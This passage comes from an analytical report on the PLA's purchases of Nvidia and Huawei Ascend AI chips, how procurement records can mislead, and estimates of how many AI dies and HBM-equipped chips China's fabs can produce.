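| Cheung and Lau | Six months of 2025 | Dozens of notices naming DeepSeek | Indirectly, through the winning companies' products |
| Reuters, in the Taipei Times | Two years to October 2025 | 35 patent applications mentioning the A100, 15 citing Ascend | Yes |
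| McFaul and Bresnick | 2023 to 2026 | Thousands of PLA requests | It noted domestic requirements but gave no count |
| WireScreen | 2019 to 2025 | More than 3,800 records, over 540 naming a model | No, it focused on American chips under export control |
| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | Contracts for at least 56 chips | No |
| Baptista | 2026 | 26 records | No |

Only CSET's study of 2020 and Reuters' patent count compare Chinese and American chips directly. Searches for restricted Nvidia hardware are biased toward Nvidia because they don't count any Ascend servers the same buyers ordered. Cheung and Lau's method is biased toward domestic chips, since a contractor that advertises domestic parts is easy to notice. Adding the studies together would therefore not give a market share.

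### How a record can mislead

A tender shows only that someone wanted a chip. WireScreen announced its study by writing that the PLA "has been acquiring" American chips, but The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the study, noted that the records do not indicate whether the controlled items reached the military. One example is Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that won a 2022 bid to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit, though the records don't show whether it delivered them. In 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. That makes delivery more plausible, but the evidence came from outside the procurement system.

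Requests for Chinese chips have the same weakness. A unit can demand domestic hardware, receive no acceptable bid, and relax the demand or drop the project. Suppliers can also exaggerate. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the PLA barred 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials, so the company's marketing claims about domestic parts need checking against actual machines.

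Counting records also hides the size of each order. The largest contract in WireScreen's study is a 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million) award from NUDT to Digital China, a distributor, for a computing cluster of 474 nodes, or linked servers. The price is about 835,000 yuan a node, but WireScreen's summary does not name the chips inside. If each node held eight accelerators, a common arrangement, the award would cover nearly 3,800 of them, far more than the 56 chips in the C4ADS count. An analyst estimating the balance between Chinese and American chips at NUDT would need to identify the chips in that cluster before counting smaller orders.

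A server's brand is a poor guide to the accelerator inside it. WireScreen found that military units often tried to put Nvidia accelerators into server cases from Sugon or Inspur, Chinese brands that the PLA had approved, so that the purchase would look domestic. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a civilian case from June 2026. A blacklisted computing centre listed two Nvidia products in a contract award, but gave the quantity as "one batch" and the brand as "Yixin", a name belonging to the Chinese reseller.

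Huawei's name can mislead in the same way. One contract that C4ADS examined, for a medical AI platform at Peking University, combines a Huawei FusionServer with Nvidia networking equipment and Dell storage. C4ADS lists no accelerator, so the Huawei server is not evidence of an Ascend chip.

The official meaning of "domestic" may also have changed. China reportedly added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to its approved list of domestic computing products only in December 2025, according to the research firm Trivium China (2025). Before then, the list included servers but no AI chips from either company. An earlier requirement for a "domestic server" may therefore have applied only to the case and main processor, allowing AI chips from any country.

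Technical specifications sometimes show that a tender for "domestic" chips is really for foreign ones. Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200* summarises a second study by Cheung and Lau, an April 2026 review of tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. Several universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) of 4.8 terabytes a second, which match the H200's specifications. Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 1.8 terabytes a second. Two of the universities also named the H200.

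The memory figure is better evidence that a buyer wanted an Nvidia chip than that it wanted a particular model, since a manufacturer can fit the same memory to different processors. It will also become less useful as a test, because Huawei has announced an Ascend 950 with 144 gigabytes, which would satisfy a request for at least 141. The study does show how buyers disguise an order. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, for example, named the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, but specified performance beyond what the H20 offers. But most of the buyers in the study were civilian universities, so it can't show how often PLA units disguise their orders.

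Renting leaves few of these traces. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to Paratera, a Chinese company that sells time on other operators' computers. WireScreen explains that under such an arrangement, the chips stay in a civilian data centre and the military sends its work there. No shipment goes to a base, and the contract may specify hours of computing but not the hardware's manufacturer. The same would be true of rented Ascend chips, so a count of server purchases misses rented computing from both suppliers.

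Public records omit secret purchases, and the unclassified requests that Probasco and colleagues collected included no major weapons systems. Officials have the most reason to insist on Chinese chips in classified systems, so public records may understate domestic use. The records could also overstate the domestic share, because a unit that obtains smuggled Nvidia chips has good reason to stop naming them in public notices, especially now that American researchers read the notices.

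Patents, by contrast, name the hardware inventors used in past experiments, which may have run a year before filing on machines that were already several years old. A laboratory that bought A100s legally in 2021 could still cite them in 2025, and Reuters could not tell whether the chips in its documents predated the ban. Ascend's 30 percent share in the patent count therefore reflects equipment from around 2023 or earlier. Its share of new purchases by the same universities is probably higher, though nobody has measured it.

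### Checking one purchase

A single purchase record can identify the buyer, the chips and the price. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to a record dated 21 October 2026 that Baptista found on the university's website. The university is one of the Seven Sons and does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It has been on the US Entity List since 2001.

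The record lists a supplier and a price, so the university had done more than ask for bids. Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, so delivery is likely, although neither the university nor Nvidia answered Reuters' questions.

The chips are probably H200s, as listed in the purchase record. The university paid about 437,000 yuan for each, while Shenzhen University paid about 257,000 yuan each for three older H100s in September. A newer, faster chip should cost more, and the buyer had no obvious reason to name a restricted American product on an order for something else.

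It is not known how the chips reached China. Reuters could not find contact details for the seller, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, and procurement records of this kind give little information about origin. The chips could have been smuggled, resold by a licensed Chinese customer, or taken from an existing data centre.

The intended user is the weakest part of the case for a military link. The university bought the chips for its management school, where researchers might study company finances or military logistics, and the purchase record doesn't show which. The record is good evidence that a university with deep military ties can buy restricted chips, but not that a weapons programme received them.

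Purchase records alone understate how much computing the university can use, because it also rents chips. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each for access to a server with eight H200s, to refine and train AI models. The university also rented access to eight A100s and eight A800s, and in April one of its institutes bought computing services that required at least 24 A100s. If the contracts all covered different servers, the university rented access to at least 56 Nvidia chips in a year when it bought two.

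One of the January rental contracts cost 441,700 yuan, or about 7,900 yuan per H200 per month. At that rate, the 20 million yuan in the PLA's Paratera contract would rent about 210 H200s for a year. The true number could be quite different, because the PLA may have wanted cheaper chips and may not have spent the full amount.

The purchase record contains no information about domestic chips, so it does not prove that the university rejected Huawei. The management school could have ordered a rack of Ascend servers in the same week, and Baptista, who was looking for restricted Nvidia hardware, would have had no reason to report it.

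### Nvidia's claim that China has enough chips

Nvidia maintains that the PLA doesn't need its products. John Rizzo had earlier claimed that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military. In June 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson repeated this claim to The Wire China, adding "with millions to spare", and called it silly to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). McFaul and Bresnick note that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA would avoid American chips for security reasons.

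Most of the orders that researchers can document are small, which supports Nvidia's point about numbers. It is also plausible that officers distrust hardware from the country they may have to fight, and the PLA's many requests for domestic technology are consistent with that. But "a few dozen" is hard to reconcile with the demand, since one PLA laboratory alone asked for 16 H100s and McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American hardware.

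Rizzo also told Reuters that using restricted products for military purposes would be "a nonstarter" without Nvidia's support, software or maintenance. Yet in June 2025, almost three years after the ban, the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system that detects targets in remote-sensing images, and said it had trained the model on A100s. According to 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a machine with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, acquired one with four the following March. These buyers evidently expected to manage without Nvidia's help.

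The requests contradict the suggestion that the military has no interest in American chips. They do not disprove Nvidia's claim about quantity, because China could have enough accelerators in total while a particular laboratory lacks the kind that runs its software. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that the PLA was seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons and that Huawei's and Cambricon's products still trailed Nvidia's (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). Reporting on the findings for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, 吳賜山 (2026) cited procurement records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen covered the same years, so its study and the Commission's report may not be independent evidence.

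Software is probably the main reason units still ask for Nvidia chips. Several tenders in the April 2026 Jamestown study required compatibility with CUDA, the platform engineers use to program those chips, which has about twenty years of libraries and tools. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and has far fewer users, and moving a program to it from CUDA means rewriting parts of the code and testing the result. Even DeepSeek reportedly had several problems trying to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the same congressional commission. A small military laboratory with a project due in three to six months would be less able to solve such problems.

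The performance of each chip also matters more to a small buyer. The H200 has 2.2 times the memory of an Ascend 910B and 2.7 times the bandwidth. A laboratory that buys two or sixteen chips can't make up the difference by linking hundreds of chips, as Huawei does in its CloudMatrix. A large PLA data centre might therefore accept Ascend while a research group in the same service insists on Nvidia.

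Some of the computing in these records isn't for AI. A PLA cyber unit that ordered A100-class servers in January 2024 required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Northwestern Polytechnical wanted its 24 rented A100s for simulating structures and fluid flow. Nvidia's chips handle many kinds of calculation, whereas Huawei designed Ascend mainly for neural networks, so requests like these are weak evidence about whether Ascend is good enough for military AI.

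Habit also favors Western chips. According to Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China, developers used Western hardware to train more than nine in ten of the 130 language models that appeared in China from 2017 to 2024, so most Chinese AI engineers learned their trade on it. Units may also find Ascend chips hard to get. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, judged that Chinese AI chips were neither plentiful nor powerful enough to meet domestic demand.

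### How far the PLA has moved to domestic chips

The evidence clearly points to a PLA shift towards domestic AI chips. CSET found no PLA orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in 2020. By 2025, a contractor that builds on Ascend had won defence contracts, academics at military-linked universities were citing Ascend in patents, and many PLA requests required domestic technology. All three signs would be very unlikely to appear if the PLA were still buying as it did in 2020, though the methods differ too much to calculate a growth rate.

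It is less clear why the PLA changed. One explanation is official policy, as the New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* notes that Chinese regulations encourage the military to use home-grown technology. The other is shortage. WireScreen found failed tenders and suppliers who could not obtain chips, and Cheung, in *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, concluded that American controls imposed meaningful constraints until January 2026. If units buy Ascend to comply with the rules, they will probably continue when Nvidia chips become easier to find, but if they buy it because they can't get anything else, some will switch back.

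Both causes probably apply, but in different places. Rules should matter most in operational systems, where security officers have a say and the machines must last for years. University laboratories have more freedom, and most of the records of restricted purchases in 2025 and 2026 come from them. That pattern also reflects where researchers looked, so it only weakly supports the idea that operational units have moved further.

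The national market is a weak guide to how much of the PLA's AI hardware is domestic. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Nvidia still supplied 34 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. That would leave about two-thirds for all other suppliers, most of them presumably Chinese. The PLA's domestic share could be higher, because it faces more pressure than a private cloud company to buy domestic products, or lower, because its laboratories run more specialised software that ties them to Nvidia. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the public evidence is consistent with a domestic share anywhere from about a third to nearly all.

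Large mixed projects make the estimate even harder. Gulf Times described a civilian tender in Urumqi for more than 8,000 H200s and 4,500 servers with Ascend 910C chips in the same computing hub. A researcher counting documents would record one mention of each chip, regardless of quantity. If the PLA rents time there, its contract might not specify which chips it will use.

To narrow the range, researchers would have to record the make and number of accelerators in every PLA award for AI servers over a fixed period, then add the rented hours. CSET already has thousands of the documents, and its promised study could do part of this. But many notices would lack a model or quantity, and the classified orders would still be missing.

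## Estimating how many processor dies the restricted fabs can make

The PLA can move to domestic chips only as fast as Chinese fabs can make them. SMIC doesn't publish its output of 7nm-class wafers, so outsiders have to estimate die production by multiplying three numbers: how many wafers the fabs process, how many dies fit on each wafer, and what share of the dies work. The number that fit can be calculated from geometry. Across plausible values for the other two, the highest estimate of yearly output is about nine times the lowest, although demand from SMIC's customers helps narrow that range.

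### Printing fine lines with coarse light

A single DUV exposure can draw parallel lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres at the closest. The wiring just above the transistors in SMIC's newest chips repeats every 32.5 nanometres, so SMIC has to build that pattern in stages.

The simplest method is to print every second line, etch it, shift the pattern by half the line spacing and print the rest. The two exposures have to line up within a few nanometres, or neighbouring wires will touch. For the densest layers, fabs use a self-aligning method. They print coarse lines, coat the sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. The film on each side remains, so one printed line becomes two. Repeating this turns two lines into four, and extra exposures trim the lines to length.

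Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found signs of both versions when they took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for SemiAnalysis. SMIC appears to have quadrupled the lines in the lowest wiring layer and doubled them in the next two. It also seems to have printed the fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors, at a spacing of 128 nanometres and then quartered that spacing. The lowest wiring layer in TSMC's comparable N6 process is coarser and appears to require only doubling.

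The extra exposures, coating and etching reduce the number of wafers SMIC's machines can finish. They also keep each wafer in the fab longer, so a fault in one machine can spoil more wafers before anyone notices. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the package, according to Tom's Hardware. At that pace, the processors Huawei finishes in December 2026 come from wafers SMIC started around April.

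### N+2, N+3 and the distance to TSMC

SMIC made the Mate 60 Pro's processor on its N+2 process and the Kirin 9030, used in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, on N+3. SMIC had published no roadmap naming these processes, and some observers thought the Kirin 9030 was a 5nm chip. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* explains that TechInsights' engineers identified the process by measuring the chip's structures, which matched a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7nm-class process.

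N+3 is a moderate improvement over N+2. Ahmad and Wagner measured its standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip, and found it 9.5 percent shorter. The transistor gates are also 9.5 percent closer together, so a cell takes up about 18 percent less area. That makes N+3 slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV and fits 107.7 million transistors into a square millimetre.

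But N6 is an old process. TechInsights found that N+3 is still significantly less dense than the 5nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. Huawei was one of TSMC's first 5nm customers before American controls cut it off in late 2020, so the best chips it can get from SMIC in 2026 are less dense than those it was buying six years ago.

The gap in efficiency is larger. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt, which is more than five times as much work per watt. Some of that gap comes from Apple's better core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing. Poor efficiency doesn't reduce the number of dies SMIC can make, but it means each die needs more electricity and cooling.

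TechInsights also doubts that N+3 suits AI accelerators. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that yields will be low because those chips are so much larger than phone processors. But Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, and Huawei had the first version in mass production early in 2026. TechInsights and Epoch AI can both be right if the buyer accepts a poor yield. TechInsights was judging commercial success, and a Chinese customer that can't buy from TSMC may pay for a wafer with mostly faulty dies.

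### From a wafer to good dies

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the partial dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and the 665 mm² die of Huawei's Ascend 910B, the terms are about 106 and 26, which leaves 80 dies. The true number is slightly lower, because the formula ignores the narrow gaps between dies where the saw cuts.

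For the 400 mm² die of the newer Ascend 950, the formula gives 143.

The number of working dies also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, the share with no defects is e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the die's area. Yield therefore falls quickly as dies get larger. Epoch AI uses this formula to calculate that a process that yields 70 percent on a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only 12 percent on an 800 mm² die. The table applies the formula to Huawei's two AI dies, with each row representing one level of process quality.

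| Yield of the 665 mm² die | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer | Yield of a 400 mm² die on the same process | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 16 | 38 percent | 54 |
| 40 percent | 32 | 58 percent | 83 |
| 60 percent | 48 | 74 percent | 105 |

At the lowest quality, the smaller die gives Huawei more than three times as many good dies per wafer and about twice as much working silicon. At the highest quality, it gives only about a third more working silicon.

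The 20 percent row has the best support. Tom's Hardware cites a reported yield of 20 percent for the 590 and 690 chips of Cambricon, which also depends on SMIC. This may be too pessimistic for Huawei, whose engineers have worked with SMIC for longer. The figure also depends on what counts as a failure, because a designer can sell some dies that miss their target speed as slower products, as Tom's Hardware points out. A 60 percent yield on SMIC's largest dies would roughly match the early test runs of TSMC's 2nm process, which seems optimistic for a fab without EUV.

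The next table shows how many good 665 mm² dies China could make in a year if it used every advanced wafer for them. These figures are upper limits, because many of those wafers go to phone chips and other processors.

| Advanced wafers per month | 20 percent yield | 40 percent yield | 60 percent yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.8 million | 7.7 million | 11.5 million |
| 45,000 | 8.6 million | 17.3 million | 25.9 million |
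| 60,000 | 11.5 million | 23.0 million | 34.6 million |

SemiAnalysis's September 2025 claim that SMIC could produce "millions of Ascend die per month" from at most 20,000 wafers a month is too high by this formula. That many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size, even if every die works. SemiAnalysis's other statements, such as tens of millions of dies a year from SMIC's whole advanced capacity, are consistent with the formula.

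### How many wafers the fabs process

The lowest figure for 2026 comes from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which relied on unnamed sources. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) relayed in February that China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware treats these as monthly figures. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) adds that some of Nikkei's sources mentioned a goal of another 500,000 wafers by 2030. These targets reflect Beijing's goals but are poor evidence of how much the fabs will produce.

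SemiAnalysis gives the highest figure. In September 2025 it estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. SemiAnalysis closely tracks purchases of chipmaking equipment, and if its forecast is based on them, it reflects how many wafers SMIC's plants could process rather than how many they finish. Output lags capacity during a fast expansion, especially when each wafer takes months to finish.

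Figures from the Swiss bank UBS draw on conversations with people in the industry. Tom's Hardware interprets the figures as China's total capacity for chips at 22/28nm and below, which would be 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. If that is right, 7nm output must be much smaller, because the total includes several older generations. But the bank's note refers to "combined capacity expansion", which could mean the capacity that fabs added that year. In that case, the figures would be of little use for estimating total capacity.

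SMIC's revenue provides a rough check on how many advanced wafers it sells. Epoch AI reports that Huawei spent about $500 million on TSMC's 7nm wafers in 2024. If that money bought the 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis counted, and roughly seven in ten dies worked, the price was a little under $10,000 a wafer. If SMIC charged $10,000, selling 60,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, or 56 percent of its record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Selling 20,000 a month would bring in 19 percent of that revenue.

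The higher share is hard to believe given how SMIC explained that quarter. Ma reported in the Global Times that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the unexpectedly high revenue to AI-related demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These products generally use older processes, so the record quarter shows that the AI boom is filling SMIC's ordinary fabs but reveals little about its 7nm output. SMIC also probably charges more than TSMC did for a comparable wafer, which makes 60,000 wafers a month even less plausible. A range of 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a month best fits the evidence for 2026, though a single reliable count of SMIC's advanced machines could overturn this estimate.

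SMIC is also no longer the only company with the process. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, the chipmaker that lost access to some American equipment in April. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* describes plans for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Though small next to SMIC's output, 3,000 wafers a month at a 40 percent yield would give more than a million good 665 mm² dies a year. A new line is unlikely to reach that yield in its first months.

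The output of the fabs linked to Huawei is harder to estimate. PXW and Dongguan Guangmao are building pilot lines, some for processes beyond 10nm, according to Tom's Hardware. A pilot line exists to test a process, so it makes few chips for sale. Two further plants dedicated to Huawei could together exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines once they are fully running. In 2025, SemiAnalysis cited reports that the Huawei fabs' combined production could exceed SMIC's as early as 2026. None of these accounts gives a wafer count, and Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers for the whole country leaves little room for a second producer of SMIC's size. It is safest to add almost nothing for these plants in 2026 and to treat them as the largest unknown in any estimate for 2028.

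### Who gets the wafers

Demand is another check on the capacity figures. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, says Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones a year, many of which need a processor from the same lines.

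The table shows estimates of how many wafers a month these three products would use, assuming 30 million phone chips the size of the Kirin 9030 (about 140 mm²), Ascend dies of 665 mm², and one die of that size in each Cambricon chip. The phone chips have a higher yield than the AI dies because they are smaller.

| Product | Wafers per month if large dies yield 20 percent | Wafers per month if large dies yield 40 percent |
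|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend dies | 8,300 | 4,200 |
| Huawei phone processors | 7,800 | 6,800 |
| Cambricon AI chips | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| Total | 18,700 | 12,300 |

With poor yields, Huawei and Cambricon alone would use nearly all of the 20,000 wafers in Nikkei's estimate. With 60,000 wafers, they would leave more than two-thirds for everyone else.

Other designers evidently can't get the capacity they want. In a July DIGITIMES commentary, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe SMIC's 7nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. One would expect this if capacity were near the bottom of the published range, but it isn't conclusive, because Chinese demand for AI chips is so strong that 15 companies might compete for any supply SMIC could offer.

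SemiAnalysis had predicted the opposite in 2025, writing that memory would replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of that year. Both assessments could be right. Officials have given Huawei priority at SMIC, so Huawei can have enough dies while Cambricon and smaller designers wait for wafers. A PLA supplier building on Ascend therefore has a safer source of dies than one building on a smaller brand.

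SemiAnalysis noted in 2025 that SMIC gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend because phone processors made better business sense. In an emergency, the government could tell Huawei to make fewer phones, which would free capacity for Ascend. Under the poor-yield assumption, moving all 7,800 phone wafers a month to the 665 mm² die would add about 1.5 million good dies a year, nearly doubling Huawei's planned output.

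There is little spare capacity elsewhere. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that Hua Hong ran above its rated capacity, at 102.8 percent. James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) reports that SMIC also told customers to expect higher prices. These utilization rates cover all of each company's processes, most of them old, so they can't show how full the 7nm lines are. Zhao expects the industry's shortage to become severe in 2027 and last until at least mid-2028.

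### The dies that TSMC made

In addition to the dies it gets from SMIC, Huawei bought a large stock of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that government sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei held all of them. SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million.

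At a 20 percent yield, SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers to match the larger figure, equal to nine months of China's entire advanced output at Nikkei's rate.

The dies Huawei had from TSMC could also account for nearly every Ascend chip it had sold by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips contain roughly 2 million dies. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, as CSIS's industry sources suggested, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million dies, which is still fewer than SemiAnalysis thinks it had from TSMC.

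In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggests that Huawei may have had most or even all of its 910B and 910C dies made in Taiwan. He points out that the Ascend 950 has less rated processing power than the older 910C. Huawei would have had less reason to switch to a smaller design if it had been getting good 665 mm² dies from SMIC. But SemiAnalysis includes SMIC's dies in its counts, and Huawei could have been saving part of its TSMC stock while it used SMIC's output, so the arithmetic shows only that Huawei didn't need SMIC for those chips.

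The Ascend processors in servers from 2024 and 2025 may therefore contain no SMIC silicon. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by about June 2026, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses the last of it during 2026. So new Ascend chips in 2027 should contain Chinese-made dies, unless Huawei finds another way to get dies from a foreign foundry.

### Huawei's faster schedule

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). Huawei also promised a new generation every year through 2029.

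A faster schedule will probably increase Huawei's need for wafers more than its supply. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both the 950 and the 960 on N+3. With no gain in density, most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. If the 960 needs twice as much silicon as the 950, the same wafers will make about half as many processors. Larger dies would also lower yields and reduce the number further, so Huawei has good reason to add more small dies instead.

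The 970, due in late 2028, will probably use a new SMIC process, N+4. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5nm process. To reach that density, SMIC would have to quadruple the lines on at least one more wiring layer, which would take still more machine time per wafer.

Huawei also plans to stack dies. At an engineering conference in May 2026, it presented what it calls the tau scaling law, which measures progress by how long data takes to move and be processed instead of by transistor size. The manufacturing technique behind it, LogicFolding, splits a processor's circuits across two or more dies and bonds them face to face, so signals travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across one die. Huawei says this can match the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031, but it calculates that density by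 dividing the number of transistors in all the layers by the area of one layer.

LogicFolding doesn't increase the number of processors a wafer can produce, because a two-layer processor needs two dies. Stacking can also increase the losses from defects. Epoch AI calculates that with a 70 percent yield on phone chips, about half of two-layer phone stacks would work, compared with roughly 1 percent of stacks built from 800 mm² dies. Huawei could avoid much of that loss by testing the dies and bonding only the good ones. It plans to use the technique in phones from 2026 and in an Ascend processor only in 2030, so LogicFolding would not affect the supply of AI dies before then.

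### Why the estimates disagree

Many of the published figures measure different things. Bloomberg's sources spoke of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips. Each of those chips holds two processor dies, so Epoch AI's estimate requires about 3 million dies.

The same confusion affects the figures for 2025. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of as many as 1.5 million dies. In its article, SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If those figures count finished chips, they would require about 2.5 million dies.

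Inventory is another source of discrepancy. According to a blog from IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, Bloomberg's projections include dies already in Huawei's inventory, along with Huawei's own estimates of yield. TSMC may therefore have made some of the 1.6 million dies, in which case SMIC would need to make fewer than 1.6 million.

Official and private estimates differ even when they count finished chips. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire, and SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 from Huawei alone. The department runs the export controls and had an interest in showing that they worked. It may also have left out chips with TSMC dies, which an estimate of what Chinese fabs can make should exclude, and this would explain much of the gap. SemiAnalysis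 argues that controls matter most for memory and should be tightened there, and a large supply of processor dies strengthens that argument.

Much of the remaining uncertainty would come from yield, which SMIC and Huawei keep secret. A buyer outside China could narrow the range by taking apart a few dozen Ascend 950s made in different months. The markings and structure of the dies would show which fab made them, and the buyer could use the number of circuits Huawei had switched off because of defects to estimate roughly how many dies it was throwing away.

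## Estimating how many finished AI chips memory and packaging allow

A processor die can't run a large AI model until a packaging plant has joined it to memory. In 2026 Chinese fabs can make more AI dies than Chinese companies can pair with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so memory limits how many of the largest accelerators Huawei can finish. A reasonable estimate for the year is 1.3 million finished Ascend chips, more than half of them without HBM.

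### What HBM does

When a language model writes, the processor reads the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for each new token, or word fragment. According to Epoch AI, two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 have different memory bandwidths: 1.6 terabytes a second for the 950PR and 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token, the 950PR can read them 16 times a second and the 950DT 40 times. The 950DT could therefore write 2.5 times as fast for a single user, even though both versions use the same processor dies. Serving many users at once produces more tokens from each read, but memory bandwidth remains a limit.

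HBM is fast because it has many data connections. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, a stack of HBM3E has 1,024 of them, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second, or about 1.2 terabytes a second in total. A stack of eight memory dies typically holds 24 gigabytes, and a stack of 12 holds 36.

To build a stack, the manufacturer etches tiny holes through each memory die and fills them with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then thins the dies, stacks them and bonds them with heat and pressure. Power and data for the top die must pass through every die below it, so one cracked die or bad joint can cut off the layers above. A faulty layer is hard to replace after bonding, so one bad die can waste the other seven in an eight-die stack. Manufacturers reduce these losses by testing dies before stacking them and by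 adding spare connections.

If each layer has the same chance p of working and faults are independent, the share of good stacks with n layers is pⁿ.

| Chance that one layer works | Good stacks with 8 layers | Good stacks with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 84 percent | 25 percent | 12 percent |
| 90 percent | 43 percent | 28 percent |
| 96 percent | 72 percent | 61 percent |
| 99 percent | 92 percent | 89 percent |

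The table helps explain why CXMT's yield is so far below that of the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In October 2026, CXMT's HBM3E yield was still 20 to 30 percent, while SK Hynix's was around 70 percent, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). With eight layers, success rates of about 84 and 96 percent per layer would produce that difference. CXMT could therefore raise its output a lot by modestly improving each layer's success rate.

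### Joining the dies to the memory

The number of finished chips depends on whichever part runs out first:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (good stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

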